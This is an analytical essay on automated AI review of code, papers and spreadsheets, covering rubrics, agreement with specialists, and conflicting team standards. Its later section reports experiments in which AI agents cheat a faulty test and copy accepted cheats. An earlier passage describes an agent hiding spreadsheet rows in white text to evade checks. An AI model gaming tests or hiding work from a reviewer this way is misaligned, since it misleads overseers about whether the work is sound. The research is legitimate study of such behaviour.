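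GPT-5.1 agreed with people's preferences on 51.5% of 1,147 answer pairs without a rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% with one written by humans. The other six models also did far better with human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a superficial judge, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be in everyday work. The tasks were also general, so the people who wrote the rubrics weren't acting as specialists in a profession.

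Rubrics written by people have gaps too, because they can only include the red flags that their writers could put into words. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that experienced evaluators recognise some qualities that they struggle to list.

### How closely do models and specialists agree?

Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade financial spreadsheets using either an expert's rubric or a general prompt written by someone with no financial expertise. The general prompt covered accuracy, completeness, formulas and presentation. The correlation between Claude's scores and the human grades was 0.204 with the general prompt and 0.627 with the rubric, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even with the rubric, Claude scored AI-made spreadsheets too generously. Human graders reached a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert, although an analyst had guided them and checked their scores.

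Written criteria made less difference when models judged essays. In *iRULER* (2026), a model's agreement with two writing tutors was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one. Language models probably know more about what makes a good essay than about how analysts lay out a buyout forecast.

Specialists also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model can match them. In the next table, models and specialists used the same written criteria. F1 here is an average over "met" and "not met" judgements, and kappa measures agreement beyond chance. On either measure, a score of 1 means complete agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version of HealthBench, and *PRBench* (2025) covers high-stakes professional reasoning.

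| Test | Measure | Model and specialist | Two specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench sample (Agnoli and colleagues) | F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| 52 HealthBench cases (*JHealthBench-L*) | F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 as grader | F1 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 as grader | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |

The models are slightly ahead in two rows and behind in two, which suggests that they agree with specialists about as well as specialists agree with each other. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) found a similar kappa of 0.589 between a model and legal experts.

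Averages like these combine easy and hard criteria. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety, where a missed red flag would do the most harm.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the causes of disagreement in 29,511 cases, 22.5% of which split physicians. Differences in individual physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and no medical specialty was clearly more contentious than the others. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, but real medical uncertainty had no effect. Most of the disagreement remained unexplained and depended on the particular case. A team might therefore gain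 more from giving its reviewer the patient's full history than from finding a better doctor to write its criteria.

Rewriting criteria until several models agree on them isn't reliable. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics in this way could make model judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

### A test for a proposed red flag

A team can ask four questions about a red flag before adding it to a reviewer's instructions. The table shows the answers for the typed number from the financial example and for a flag for research without a preregistration.

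| Question | Number typed into a forecast formula | No preregistration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What fault does it signal? | The forecast ignores changes to an assumption | The authors may have chosen the analysis after seeing the results |
| How often is it wrong? | Rarely, if the reviewer can recognise input cells | Often, in exploratory research |
| Who can say so? | An analyst, who can change the assumption and watch the result | Experts on research methods, who disagree |
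| How would authors adapt? | Move the number to an input cell | Register a vague plan, or avoid exploratory questions |

The second question needs a measurement. A specialist could check 30 pieces of work that the flag catches and 30 that it passes. Even if all 30 catches are real faults, up to about 10% of everything the flag catches could be false alarms. Where the fault is a matter of judgement, two specialists should check the sample separately, because physicians would often disagree about borderline cases.

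A hard-coded number is a reliable enough red flag to justify a precise rule that can block a spreadsheet. A missing preregistration is better raised as a question to the authors, who may have a good reason for it.

Even a good red flag can become less reliable once authors or their AI agents adapt to it. One agent in the finance experiment avoided a standard spreadsheet function by building about 88 hidden rows, with labels in white text on a white background. A reviewer that looked only for typed numbers might pass that spreadsheet, so the team should repeat the check after authors and their agents have learned what the reviewer looks for.

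## Should the reviewer follow official rules, respected reviewers or the people affected?

Specialists can judge whether a red flag is reliable, but other people may have a better claim to decide what the reviewer does about it. Suppose a clinic's software team removes the page where patients confirm an appointment, to make booking faster. The program works, but the change has no test, and the new code reads the database directly instead of using the team's shared functions. The table shows how an automated reviewer might treat this change under five standards.

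| Whose standard | The reviewer's response |
| --- | --- |
| The organisation, whose written rules require a test for every change | Blocks the change because it has no test |
| The team's most respected engineer | Asks the author to use the shared functions |
| The team, judged by what it usually does | Approves, since the team seldom insists on tests |
| The patients | Objects that people will book the wrong day without noticing |
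| The vendor of the tool | Reports nothing, since the program has no bug |

One reason to prefer a standard is that it is accurate, meaning that the faults it identifies cause harm. The other is that the people behind it have a right to decide, because they are responsible for the work or have to live with it. The respected engineer is probably the best judge of whether the database code will cause trouble later, but has no special right to decide how many wrong bookings patients should put up with.

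### The organisation's written rules

Authors can read written rules before starting work and challenge them afterwards. The organisation is also accountable for the results, which gives it a strong claim to set the standard. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, now uses AI to enforce engineering standards that used to be passive documents, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026).

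Official rules can also bring a reviewer's scores closer to people's. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three freely downloadable models rate 1,500 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. The models rated each paper from 1 to 10, either with no guidelines or with the official reviewer guidelines of ICLR, NeurIPS (another leading machine-learning conference) or ARR (a reviewing service for research on language technology).

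For each paper, let m be the model's rating and h the average human rating. The error is the square root of the average of (m − h)², so large mistakes count heavily. Lower is better.

| Model | No guidelines | ARR | ICLR | NeurIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 3.18 | 2.91 | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 3.27 | 2.91 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 3.32 | 2.89 | 2.51 |

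Official guidelines reduced the error in eight of the nine comparisons. Li and colleagues conclude that criteria refined through years of conference practice also work well for automated reviewers.

However, all three models came closer to ICLR reviewers' ratings with the NeurIPS guidelines than with ICLR's own. But this advantage disappeared when ChatGPT rewrote each venue's guidelines as short instructions. The NeurIPS version then gave the largest error of the three for every model, between 3.08 and 3.32. The rewriting may have lost something useful, since one review written under the original text refers to a numbered checklist that the short version lacks.

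Even the lower errors are large. Average ratings at ICLR mostly fall between 3 and 8, so a reviewer that gave every paper 5.5 without reading it would rarely be wrong by more than 2.5 points and would probably beat nearly every result in the table. Li and colleagues didn't include such a reviewer, so their results are better evidence of which guidelines help than of whether these models can review papers.

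Another problem with written rules is that people may have stopped following them. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a team that let code be merged with only an AI tool's approval. The team also agreed on some norms, such as asking a person to look at riskier changes, but abandoned most of them within a few weeks. An automated reviewer could have held the team to its agreement. Whether the team would have welcomed that depends on why people stopped following the norms. They may have forgotten them under pressure or found that they weren't worth the trouble.

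### The most respected reviewers

Good reviewers notice things that nobody has put in a rule, and their colleagues already trust them. A team can also learn from their past reviews without asking them to write anything new. But relying on them risks making one person's taste everyone's standard, as could happen with the engineer who tuned Anthropic's evaluator.

Li and colleagues tried a version of this approach. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read 30 "good" human reviews and write a checklist of what the reviewers praised and criticised, then do the same with 30 "bad" reviews. In a further version, the model gave a paper one point for each of ten strengths, subtracted one for each of ten weaknesses, and converted the total to a rating from 1 to 10.

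| Model | Checklist from good reviews | Checklist from bad reviews | Good reviews, with points | Bad reviews, with points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.22 | 3.14 | 4.42 | 4.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.13 | 3.06 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The checklists from good reviews always did worse than the ICLR and NeurIPS guidelines, and for one model they did worse than no guidelines. But the checklists from bad reviews did slightly better than those from good ones for two of the three models. This makes the study a weak test of imitating *respected* reviewers. Li and colleagues scored reviews on their length, their references to other research, their consistency and how close their submission date was to the average. A review could earn as many points for its date as for its length. None of the criteria measured whether the reviewer was right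 or whether anyone admired their work.

Adding points made every result worse, and Li and colleagues conclude that models should be free to judge a paper as a whole. But the problem may lie in these particular checklists. Every item has the same weight, so a paper with eight strengths and three weaknesses gets a total of 5 and a rating of 8, which means "accept", even if one of the weaknesses is fatal. Some questions are also on the wrong list. In the checklist from good reviews, whether the results support the paper's main claims is listed under weaknesses, so a model that followed the instructions literally would take a point off a paper whose results did support them. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the checklist from bad reviews did about as badly without it. Still, the result is stronger evidence against crude scoring than against rubrics in general. In the RubricBench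 experiment, rubrics written by people greatly improved a model's agreement with human preferences.

A rule drawn from a reviewer's comments may also contain things the reviewer never wrote. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) studies a system at the Japanese company GA technologies that turns old review comments into rules. The researchers traced 12 of the rules back to the original discussions and had a model compare the texts clause by clause. Of 56 clauses, only 2 were explicit in the discussions. Another 38 added conditions to something a person had written, and 16 had no source the researchers could find.

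In one case, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and a maximum for the number of items in a request. The system's rule added the reason that work repeated for every item can slow a service down or make it easier to attack. Two months later, the system cited this rule when it objected to code that sent a notification for every record. The objection may well have been good, and the system's records show that a fix followed. But the original reviewer's reputation doesn't support the objection, since the reviewer had commented only on the size of a request.

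A team could give the automated reviewer the original discussion instead of a rule distilled from it. In a test by Asada and colleagues, a model with only the discussion caught 8 of 10 planted problems, while a model with the distilled rule caught all 10. The sample is too small to show a real difference.

Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, raises a deeper objection to imitation. When an experienced engineer reads a change and says "I don't understand this", the confusion is itself the finding, because the code may be too complex or its purpose unclear. A language model can process code that would baffle a person, so it doesn't give the same warning. A model might learn to predict what will confuse people, but a team would have to check those predictions against real readers. Losing this warning matters most where people still have to maintain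 the code.

### What the team actually does

Unlike a team's rules, which describe what it meant to do, its past reviews show what people cared about enough to mention. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate Huston (2026), a former engineering manager, tried to recover a team's standard from those reviews. She chose an open-source project she knew, with a team of mixed experience. AI agents read 4,176 comments and summaries by twelve strong reviewers, covering about 20 months and more than 1,700 pull requests. They found around 300 patterns, grouped them into 67 themes and turned the themes into 57 checks. They also set aside 16 norms that authors had disputed at least once, and recommended that no machine enforce them.

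The agents then applied the checks to about 500 pull requests merged since the start of September, using the version of each pull request that the first reviewer saw. More than half would have failed at least one check. The checks found about 700 issues, and reviewers, including the AI tools that the project already used, had never raised 71% of them.

| Kind of check | Number of checks | Issues raised by a person or an AI tool | Issues raised by a person |
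| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement, such as whether parts of a program can safely run at once | 12 | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 11 | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 8 | 14% | 9% |
| Faults that ordinary software could detect | 26 | 10% | 5% |

Whether a problem was raised also depended on who was reviewing. Reviewers raised between 0% and 38% of the issues in the changes they read, with a median of about 20%. In 65 cases, a reviewer objected to a problem in one change and let the same problem through in another. Since 92% of the pull requests had exactly one human reviewer, nobody else was likely to catch what that person missed.

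Huston then checked whether the missed issues mattered. Of the 345 issues that the agents could trace, 20 were followed by a bug fix or a reversal on the same lines. Based on the rate for other new code in the same pull requests, adjusted for size, about 17 would have been expected anyway. Only about half of the 20 changes plausibly concerned the problem the check described. The difference of three could easily be chance, but the counts are so small that a real increase of as much as 80% would also fit the data.

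Huston gives several reasons for caution. The agents simulated the automatic checks instead of running them. They could also see the review history, and because the checks came from the same reviewers' comments, the figures for judgement probably look better than they should. A second pass over every eighth pull request agreed with about nine in ten of the findings it was confident about. The agents could not see discussions outside GitHub. The follow-up lasted between two and 42 days and counted only bugs, so it would miss a poor design that makes changes harder over the next year.

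The study also shows that "what the team does" can mean two things. Seven of the twelve reviewers had asked for missing tests, but reviewers asked for only about 14% of the tests missing from the recent changes. An automated reviewer that learned from the comments would ask for tests every time, while one that learned from what the team accepted would hardly ever ask.

### Enforcing what nobody agreed

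Every reviewer in Huston's study objected to leftover dead code, but only half raised the architecture rule that came up most often. That rule concerned dependency injection, in which a component receives the other parts it needs instead of creating them itself. The remaining reviewers may have disagreed with the rule, missed violations, or not seen code where it applied.

There is a good argument for letting a machine enforce the rule anyway. The outcome of a review now depends on which reviewer picks up the change. A machine would apply the rule to every author in the same way, so authors would know in advance what to expect.

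But consistent enforcement would also impose the preference of half the reviewers on everyone, even though they never won the others over in discussion. An author can argue with a colleague who prefers dependency injection, and the colleague may give way. If the automated reviewer can block a change, the author has to follow the rule or find someone with permission to override it. The fairness argument is therefore a reason for the team to decide on a rule, but it doesn't favor either side.

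Setting aside disputed norms, as Huston's agents did, is a sensible start, but silence is weak evidence of agreement. A junior developer who disagrees with a senior reviewer may make the change without objecting. The team could instead mark each of the 57 checks as agreed, rejected or undecided, which would probably take a few hours. The automated reviewer could then block work only for failing agreed checks and raise the undecided ones as questions.

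Many rules from past practice won't matter much. During 65 days at GA technologies, 464 extracted rules had at least one opportunity to apply, but only 94 of them produced a comment with a recorded code change. Counting how often the system cites a rule can mislead, because 45 of 79 sampled comments that cited a rule didn't ask for any change.

### The people who use the work

The patients in the clinic example have to live with the mistakes the new booking page causes. They have a strong claim to be heard, because work can meet every internal rule and still fail the people it is for. But a team can't consult patients about 50 changes a day, so it might ask a model to judge the work as a patient would.

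*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested role-play of this kind on tasks where people's backgrounds can matter. In existing data, 971 people had rated the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets or the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. The study had 23 freely downloadable models rate the same texts, with and without a profile that gave a gender, age, race or level of education.

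They compared the whole spread of ratings because an average can hide a disagreement. For one comment, four men and four women gave the same average rating. Two men chose the second point on the scale and two the third, while two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Let D be the smallest amount of movement that turns one spread into the other, counting the share of ratings moved times the number of steps. Here, half the ratings move one step down and a quarter move two steps up, so D = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. On a five-point scale, the similarity score is

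s = 1 − D ÷ 4

which gives 0.75 for these two groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Without a profile, the models' judgments were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people, and about equally close to those of men and women. Leaving out the profile therefore doesn't make a model a neutral judge.

Adding a profile often didn't help. The next table shows results for offensiveness, rated from 0 to 1, from models trained to follow instructions, like those in commercial products. If a model represented a group faithfully, adding the profile would shift its ratings by about as much as the group's ratings differ from the overall average.

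| Group | How the group's ratings differ from the average | How far the profile moved the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, yet the models rated comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. In both cases the models seem to have followed a stereotype. The models' match with Black annotators fell by 0.074 on the similarity score, equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. Telling a model that it was both Black and a woman worsened its match with Black women by 0.087.

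Averaged over all three tasks, profiles improved the match for White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They worsened it for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues say profiles helped majority groups and hurt minorities, a description that fits the results for race better than those for education. The harm was mostly on offensiveness, and no minority profile worsened the match on politeness.

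Models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions improved for every group, so that training may be the source of the problem. Larger models matched people better overall, but they were no better at taking on a particular group's view. The evidence covers only three tasks in English, and few Black or Asian people rated each text. It also leaves out the leading commercial models, which might do better. Even so, a clinic that wants to know what its patients think should ask some of them and use their answers to write the reviewer's rules.

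### When people can't see the harm

People can also like something that is bad for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The friend's replies more often endorsed the writer's account of what happened and who was to blame, while the therapist's offered another way of looking at the situation.

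Lay raters found the different replies similarly helpful and desirable. They noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. Two model judges' ratings agreed substantially with those of the clinically trained raters. A reviewer trained on lay ratings alone would therefore be unlikely to flag a reply that fuels somebody's anger.

However, the raters hadn't written the posts, and the people who had might have noticed different things. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, because the writer may be right about what happened. Clinical training makes someone better at spotting endorsement, but it doesn't give them the right to decide whether a stranger wants comfort or a challenge.

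The people affected by a review are often good judges of whether it is useful to them. When the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference tried out AI reviews, it surveyed authors, reviewers and the people who oversee them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that they preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions, but complained that the AI reviews were too long and poor at identifying which problems mattered most. Authors could have a reason to favour a lenient reviewer, so their satisfaction can't be the only measure.

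### The vendor by default

A vendor sees more reviews than any single team and can test its instructions on all of them, so its defaults are a reasonable start for a team with no time to write its own. Vendors' defaults may also be spreading, as vendors keep releasing new review tools. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that in November Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests.

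The vendor has the weakest claim of the five to decide. It doesn't know what a particular project is for, and its customers suffer most of the harm from a missed fault. It also has a commercial reason to avoid comments that annoy developers, whether or not the comments are right.

Anthropic's review product doesn't block merges by default, but the company's Claude Code team requires authors to resolve open findings before merging, according to Wang. A classifier determines whether zero, one or two people must approve a change, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team judges the arrangement partly by how often it has to reverse a change or deal with an incident. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reversed fell by more than 40%.

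Good results aren't due to the AI reviewer alone, because the team also relies on tests and gradual releases. Reversals and incidents are still a better guide than developers' reactions, since they show what happened after the review. But they leave out harms that nobody traces back to a change, such as when a patient misses an appointment and blames themselves.

### "Agrees with humans"

Researchers usually test an automated reviewer by measuring how well it agrees with people, which requires choosing whose judgement to use. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 models with human annotators on 1,994 items. Three annotators rated each item. All came from a North American pool, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results. The guideline study used the average rating from ICLR's reviewers as its measure of "human judgement".

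Suppose the clinic's engineers and its patients would each block 20 of 100 changes, but only 5 changes are on both lists. A reviewer that copies the engineers agrees with them on all 100 changes but with the patients on only 70, because the two groups disagree about 30. A reviewer that never blocks anything would agree with the patients on 80. The team could therefore truthfully advertise 100% agreement with humans for a reviewer that, by this measure, serves patients worse than having no reviewer.

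Averaging everyone's views doesn't remove the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people graded AI-written analyses of human-rights cases. They agreed on which of three set-ups was best, but agreement between their comprehensiveness scores was only 0.09, barely better than chance. Three model judges agreed with each other more, at 0.41, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they match the human view, and the human graders may not have shared a single view.

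The choice of whom to consult matters most in contested cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different models labeled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. A team could save effort by running several models on the same work and asking people only about the cases where the models disagree, though it would still have to choose whom to ask.

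### Accuracy and the right to decide

Even a better measurement of which standard predicts bugs, complaints or a committee's decisions can't show who should have the final word. If matching ICLR's past reviewers were all that mattered, ICLR should give automated reviewers the NeurIPS guidelines. But the conference's organisers may want reviewers to change, for example to give more credit to careful work with unsurprising results. An automated reviewer that followed the new policy would then agree less with past ratings, as the organisers intended.

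Letting whoever is most accurate decide, as some people argue we should, works for questions of fact, such as whether a function can crash. It works less well when a decision trades one person's convenience against another's risk, because predicting both well doesn't determine how much each should count.

Organisations already divide this authority among people. Google requires three kinds of approval for a code change. Another engineer checks that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase accepts it, and someone qualified in the programming language approves the style. One person can give all three approvals if they hold all three kinds of authority.

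The clinic could divide the decisions about its booking change in a similar way. Whether patients will book the wrong day is a factual question, which the team can investigate by watching 20 patients use the new page. The engineers who maintain the database code should decide whether the change has to use the shared functions, and the organisation can insist on a test because it is responsible for failures. The clinic and its patients should decide how many wrong bookings they would accept in return for a faster page, and the automated reviewer can't grade that part of the change until it has their answer.

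## What happens when each team sets its own standard?

The clinic can settle the argument over its booking page in a few meetings, because one team builds the page. A hospital group with 40 software teams would need 40 such discussions and could end up with 40 standards. Local standards suit local work, but they can also cause problems. The same work passes in one team and fails in another, and nobody can compare the teams' pass rates. Authors can take their work to the team with the most lenient reviewer, and faults that one team tolerates can spread to the others.

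Nobody seems to have compared organisations where every team sets its own reviewer's standard with similar organisations that share one. The case against separate standards relies instead on arithmetic, experiments about related problems and the experience of a few companies.

### The same change passes and fails

Suppose two teams in the hospital group each need a page that displays test results, and an AI agent writes nearly identical code for both. Neither page records who has looked at a result. One team's REVIEW.md lists a missing access record as an Important finding, while the other team's file doesn't mention it. The first team fixes the problem, and the second releases its page unchanged.

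Unlike a difference in how teams name variables, this one matters, because a patient can find out who opened a result in one department but not in another, and there is no medical reason for that.

Review products make it easy for teams to set different standards, because each repository's REVIEW.md can define Important findings differently. Anthropic also lets the tech lead decide how much human approval a change needs, and each team decide whether a finding blocks a merge. The same comment can therefore stop one team's release while another team is free to ignore it. Even a single team can get two different verdicts. This happened when Anthropic's local and hosted reviews followed different files.

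### Pass rates that can't be compared

A manager at the hospital group who wants to know which teams do the best work can't rely on the share of changes that pass review, as the invented figures below show.

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes with a serious fault | 10% | 5% |
| Faulty changes that the reviewer blocks | 50% | 90% |
| Sound changes that the reviewer blocks | 2% | 10% |
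| Pass rate | 93% | 86% |
| Faulty changes among those that pass | 5.4% | 0.6% |

Team A has the higher pass rate, although it makes twice as many faulty changes and about nine times the share of its released work is faulty. If q is the share of faulty changes, R the share of those that the reviewer blocks and f the share of sound changes that it blocks, then

pass rate = 1 − q × R − (1 − q) × f

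The manager sees one number that depends on three unknowns, two of which, R and f, describe the reviewer. If every team used the same reviewer, R and f would be roughly equal across teams, so a difference in pass rates would at least suggest a difference in the work.

Counting findings doesn't solve the problem, since a team can halve its Important findings by narrowing the definition of Important. Counting how often teams reverse a change is better, but a team that tolerates a fault has no reason to reverse the change that introduced it.

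### Choosing the easiest gate

An author whose change fails at one gate can sometimes try another. Code normally has to pass the gate of the repository it belongs to, but authors often have some choice of repository. A function that three teams will use could go into any of their repositories. Researchers openly do something similar when they send a rejected paper to another conference.

Suppose a bad change has a 20% chance of getting through each of three independent gates, and one pass is enough. The chance that all three gates stop it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so it gets through 1 − 0.512 = 0.488, or about 49% of the time. With a chance p at each of n gates, the general formula is

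1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The figure is 89% at ten gates. Few people would try that many, but an AI agent could do it with little effort if nobody limited its attempts.

Gates are independent only if a miss at one doesn't make a miss at the next any more likely. Three gates that use the same model with similar instructions will tend to miss the same faults, so they aren't independent. Suppose all three gates give the same verdict on the bad change in a share s of cases, and decide independently in the rest. The chance that the change gets through at least one gate is then 0.2s + 0.488(1 − s). The last column of the table shows what happens when a change has to pass all three.

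| Share of cases with a common verdict | One pass is enough | All three must pass it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 0.8% |
| Half | 34% | 10% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

When reviewers share the same errors, shopping around is less worthwhile because an author who fails once will probably fail again. Shared errors also remove most of the added protection from requiring approval by several reviewers, so a company that runs three copies of one reviewer in a row may get little more protection than it would from one.

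Gates with different standards are worse than gates with the same standard whose results differ only by chance. If the three gates let through 5%, 20% and 50% of bad changes, an author who knows this can go straight to the most lenient gate and have a 50% chance of getting a bad change through in one attempt.

Authors who try a second gate are sometimes rescuing sound work from a false alarm rather than abusing the system. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are bad, and each gate independently passes 90% of sound changes and 20% of bad ones. One gate passes 810 sound changes and 20 bad ones, so 2.4% of released work is bad. If authors can try three gates, 899 sound changes and 49 bad ones get through, and the bad share rises to about 5%. A company that stops authors from switching gates should therefore give them a way to appeal. How often authors inside companies shop for a lenient reviewer is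 unknown.

### How a tolerated fault spreads

People and AI agents both learn what is acceptable partly from the work around them. If one team lets a shortcut through, an agent working for another team may find it in the shared code and copy it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how this happens among AI agents, using 20,111 sessions.

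Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to return the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions. The system usually labeled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and everything else as rejected.

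Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when working alone and 4% cheated when their record contained only honest work. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. The size of this effect depends on the model. In a later test, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

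An easy gate could also lead agents to cheat before there was anything to copy. Of 68 lone agents that learned that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and had not been told this.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying less than one might hope. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both may be right. Agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. But even a rejected cheat gives them working code for passing a test that every correct solution fails.

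It also seems much easier to stop a bad example before it is approved than to undo the effect of the approval later. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record listed as accepted. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

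Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, cheating did not spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The habit also weakened when work passed to a new agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

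Every agent in these experiments had the same rule, and the cheat broke it, so the experiments did not test what happens when teams have different standards. In the hospital group, a missing access record would break the strict team's rule but not the lenient team's, and the strict team's agent might recognise that the example came from elsewhere. Vaid's results make it plausible that the agent would treat another team's approval as permission, but nobody has shown that it would. Every task was also a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

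### One text, several standards

Giving every team the same written rules doesn't guarantee that they all apply the same standard, because different models can interpret the rules differently.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, from Anthropic, the AI company Thinking Machines and two research programmes, gave three models the full text of the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. They asked each model whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as a violation or as unclear, compared with 36.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.5% for OpenAI's o3.

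Any two of the judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, or 72% on average. Judges that flagged responses at these rates but paid no attention to the content would agree on about 52%. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

(72 − 52) ÷ (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42

In one example, a parent asked for a homeschool science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false. Claude, another judge, failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it unreliable. In another example, a model explained in general terms how banks assess loans. Claude passed the response as educational, while o3 failed it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

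Claude was therefore the stricter judge on the science course and the more lenient one on the loans, so an organisation couldn't fix the problem by telling one judge to be more lenient. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the text rather than carelessness.

How an organisation combines several judges' verdicts also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the scenarios where OpenAI's own models behaved most differently, all five models' responses failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of the judges had to object and 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough. Two departments could use the same text and the same three judges and still report very different results.

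The scenarios were unusually hard because the researchers designed them to make two values conflict, such as doing what the user asks and giving honest business advice. Judges would disagree far less about a rule such as "never store a password in plain text." Newer models have also replaced all three judges. The study is most useful for finding vague rules, since the cases where the judges disagreed show which sentences need a definition or an example.

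People have the same difficulty. In two older experiments, which remain the best-known human comparison, the NeurIPS conference sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Committees choosing at random would have agreed on 23.5%.

In the 2021 experiment, the two committees applied different thresholds even though they shared a conference and its rules. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that they reached opposite decisions on 23.0% of the papers, compared with about 35% if they had chosen at random. The figure falls to 16.0% if near misses, such as a rejection that one committee had marked as open to change, count as agreement. But in at least 13 cases, one committee rejected a paper that the other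 had chosen for a "spotlight" presentation.

### Reasons to let standards differ

Some differences between teams' standards are worth keeping, because the same fault does more damage in some places than in others. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani writes that what makes a good review depends on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will last, and how many people have to understand it. A weekend prototype for one person scores low on all three, so requiring tests for every function would take its author hours without protecting anyone.

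However, a team's size and a project's label are poor guides to the stakes. *Code Review That Scales* (2025) contrasts three people building a small internal tool with 50 people building a trading platform. Giving both the same long checklist wastes attention. But the small tool may hold a credential, such as a password, that lets it change live data, and a reviewer should examine that part of the code as carefully as anything on the trading platform. It is safer to relax the rules based on what the code can access than on who wrote it.

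Another argument for variety is that one reviewer used everywhere misses the same faults everywhere. Suppose ten teams introduce the same fault, and any reviewer has a 20% chance of missing that kind of fault. On average two teams miss it, whether they share a reviewer or not. But the chance that all ten miss it is 20% with a shared reviewer and about one in ten million with ten independent reviewers. If any team catches the fault, it can warn the others.

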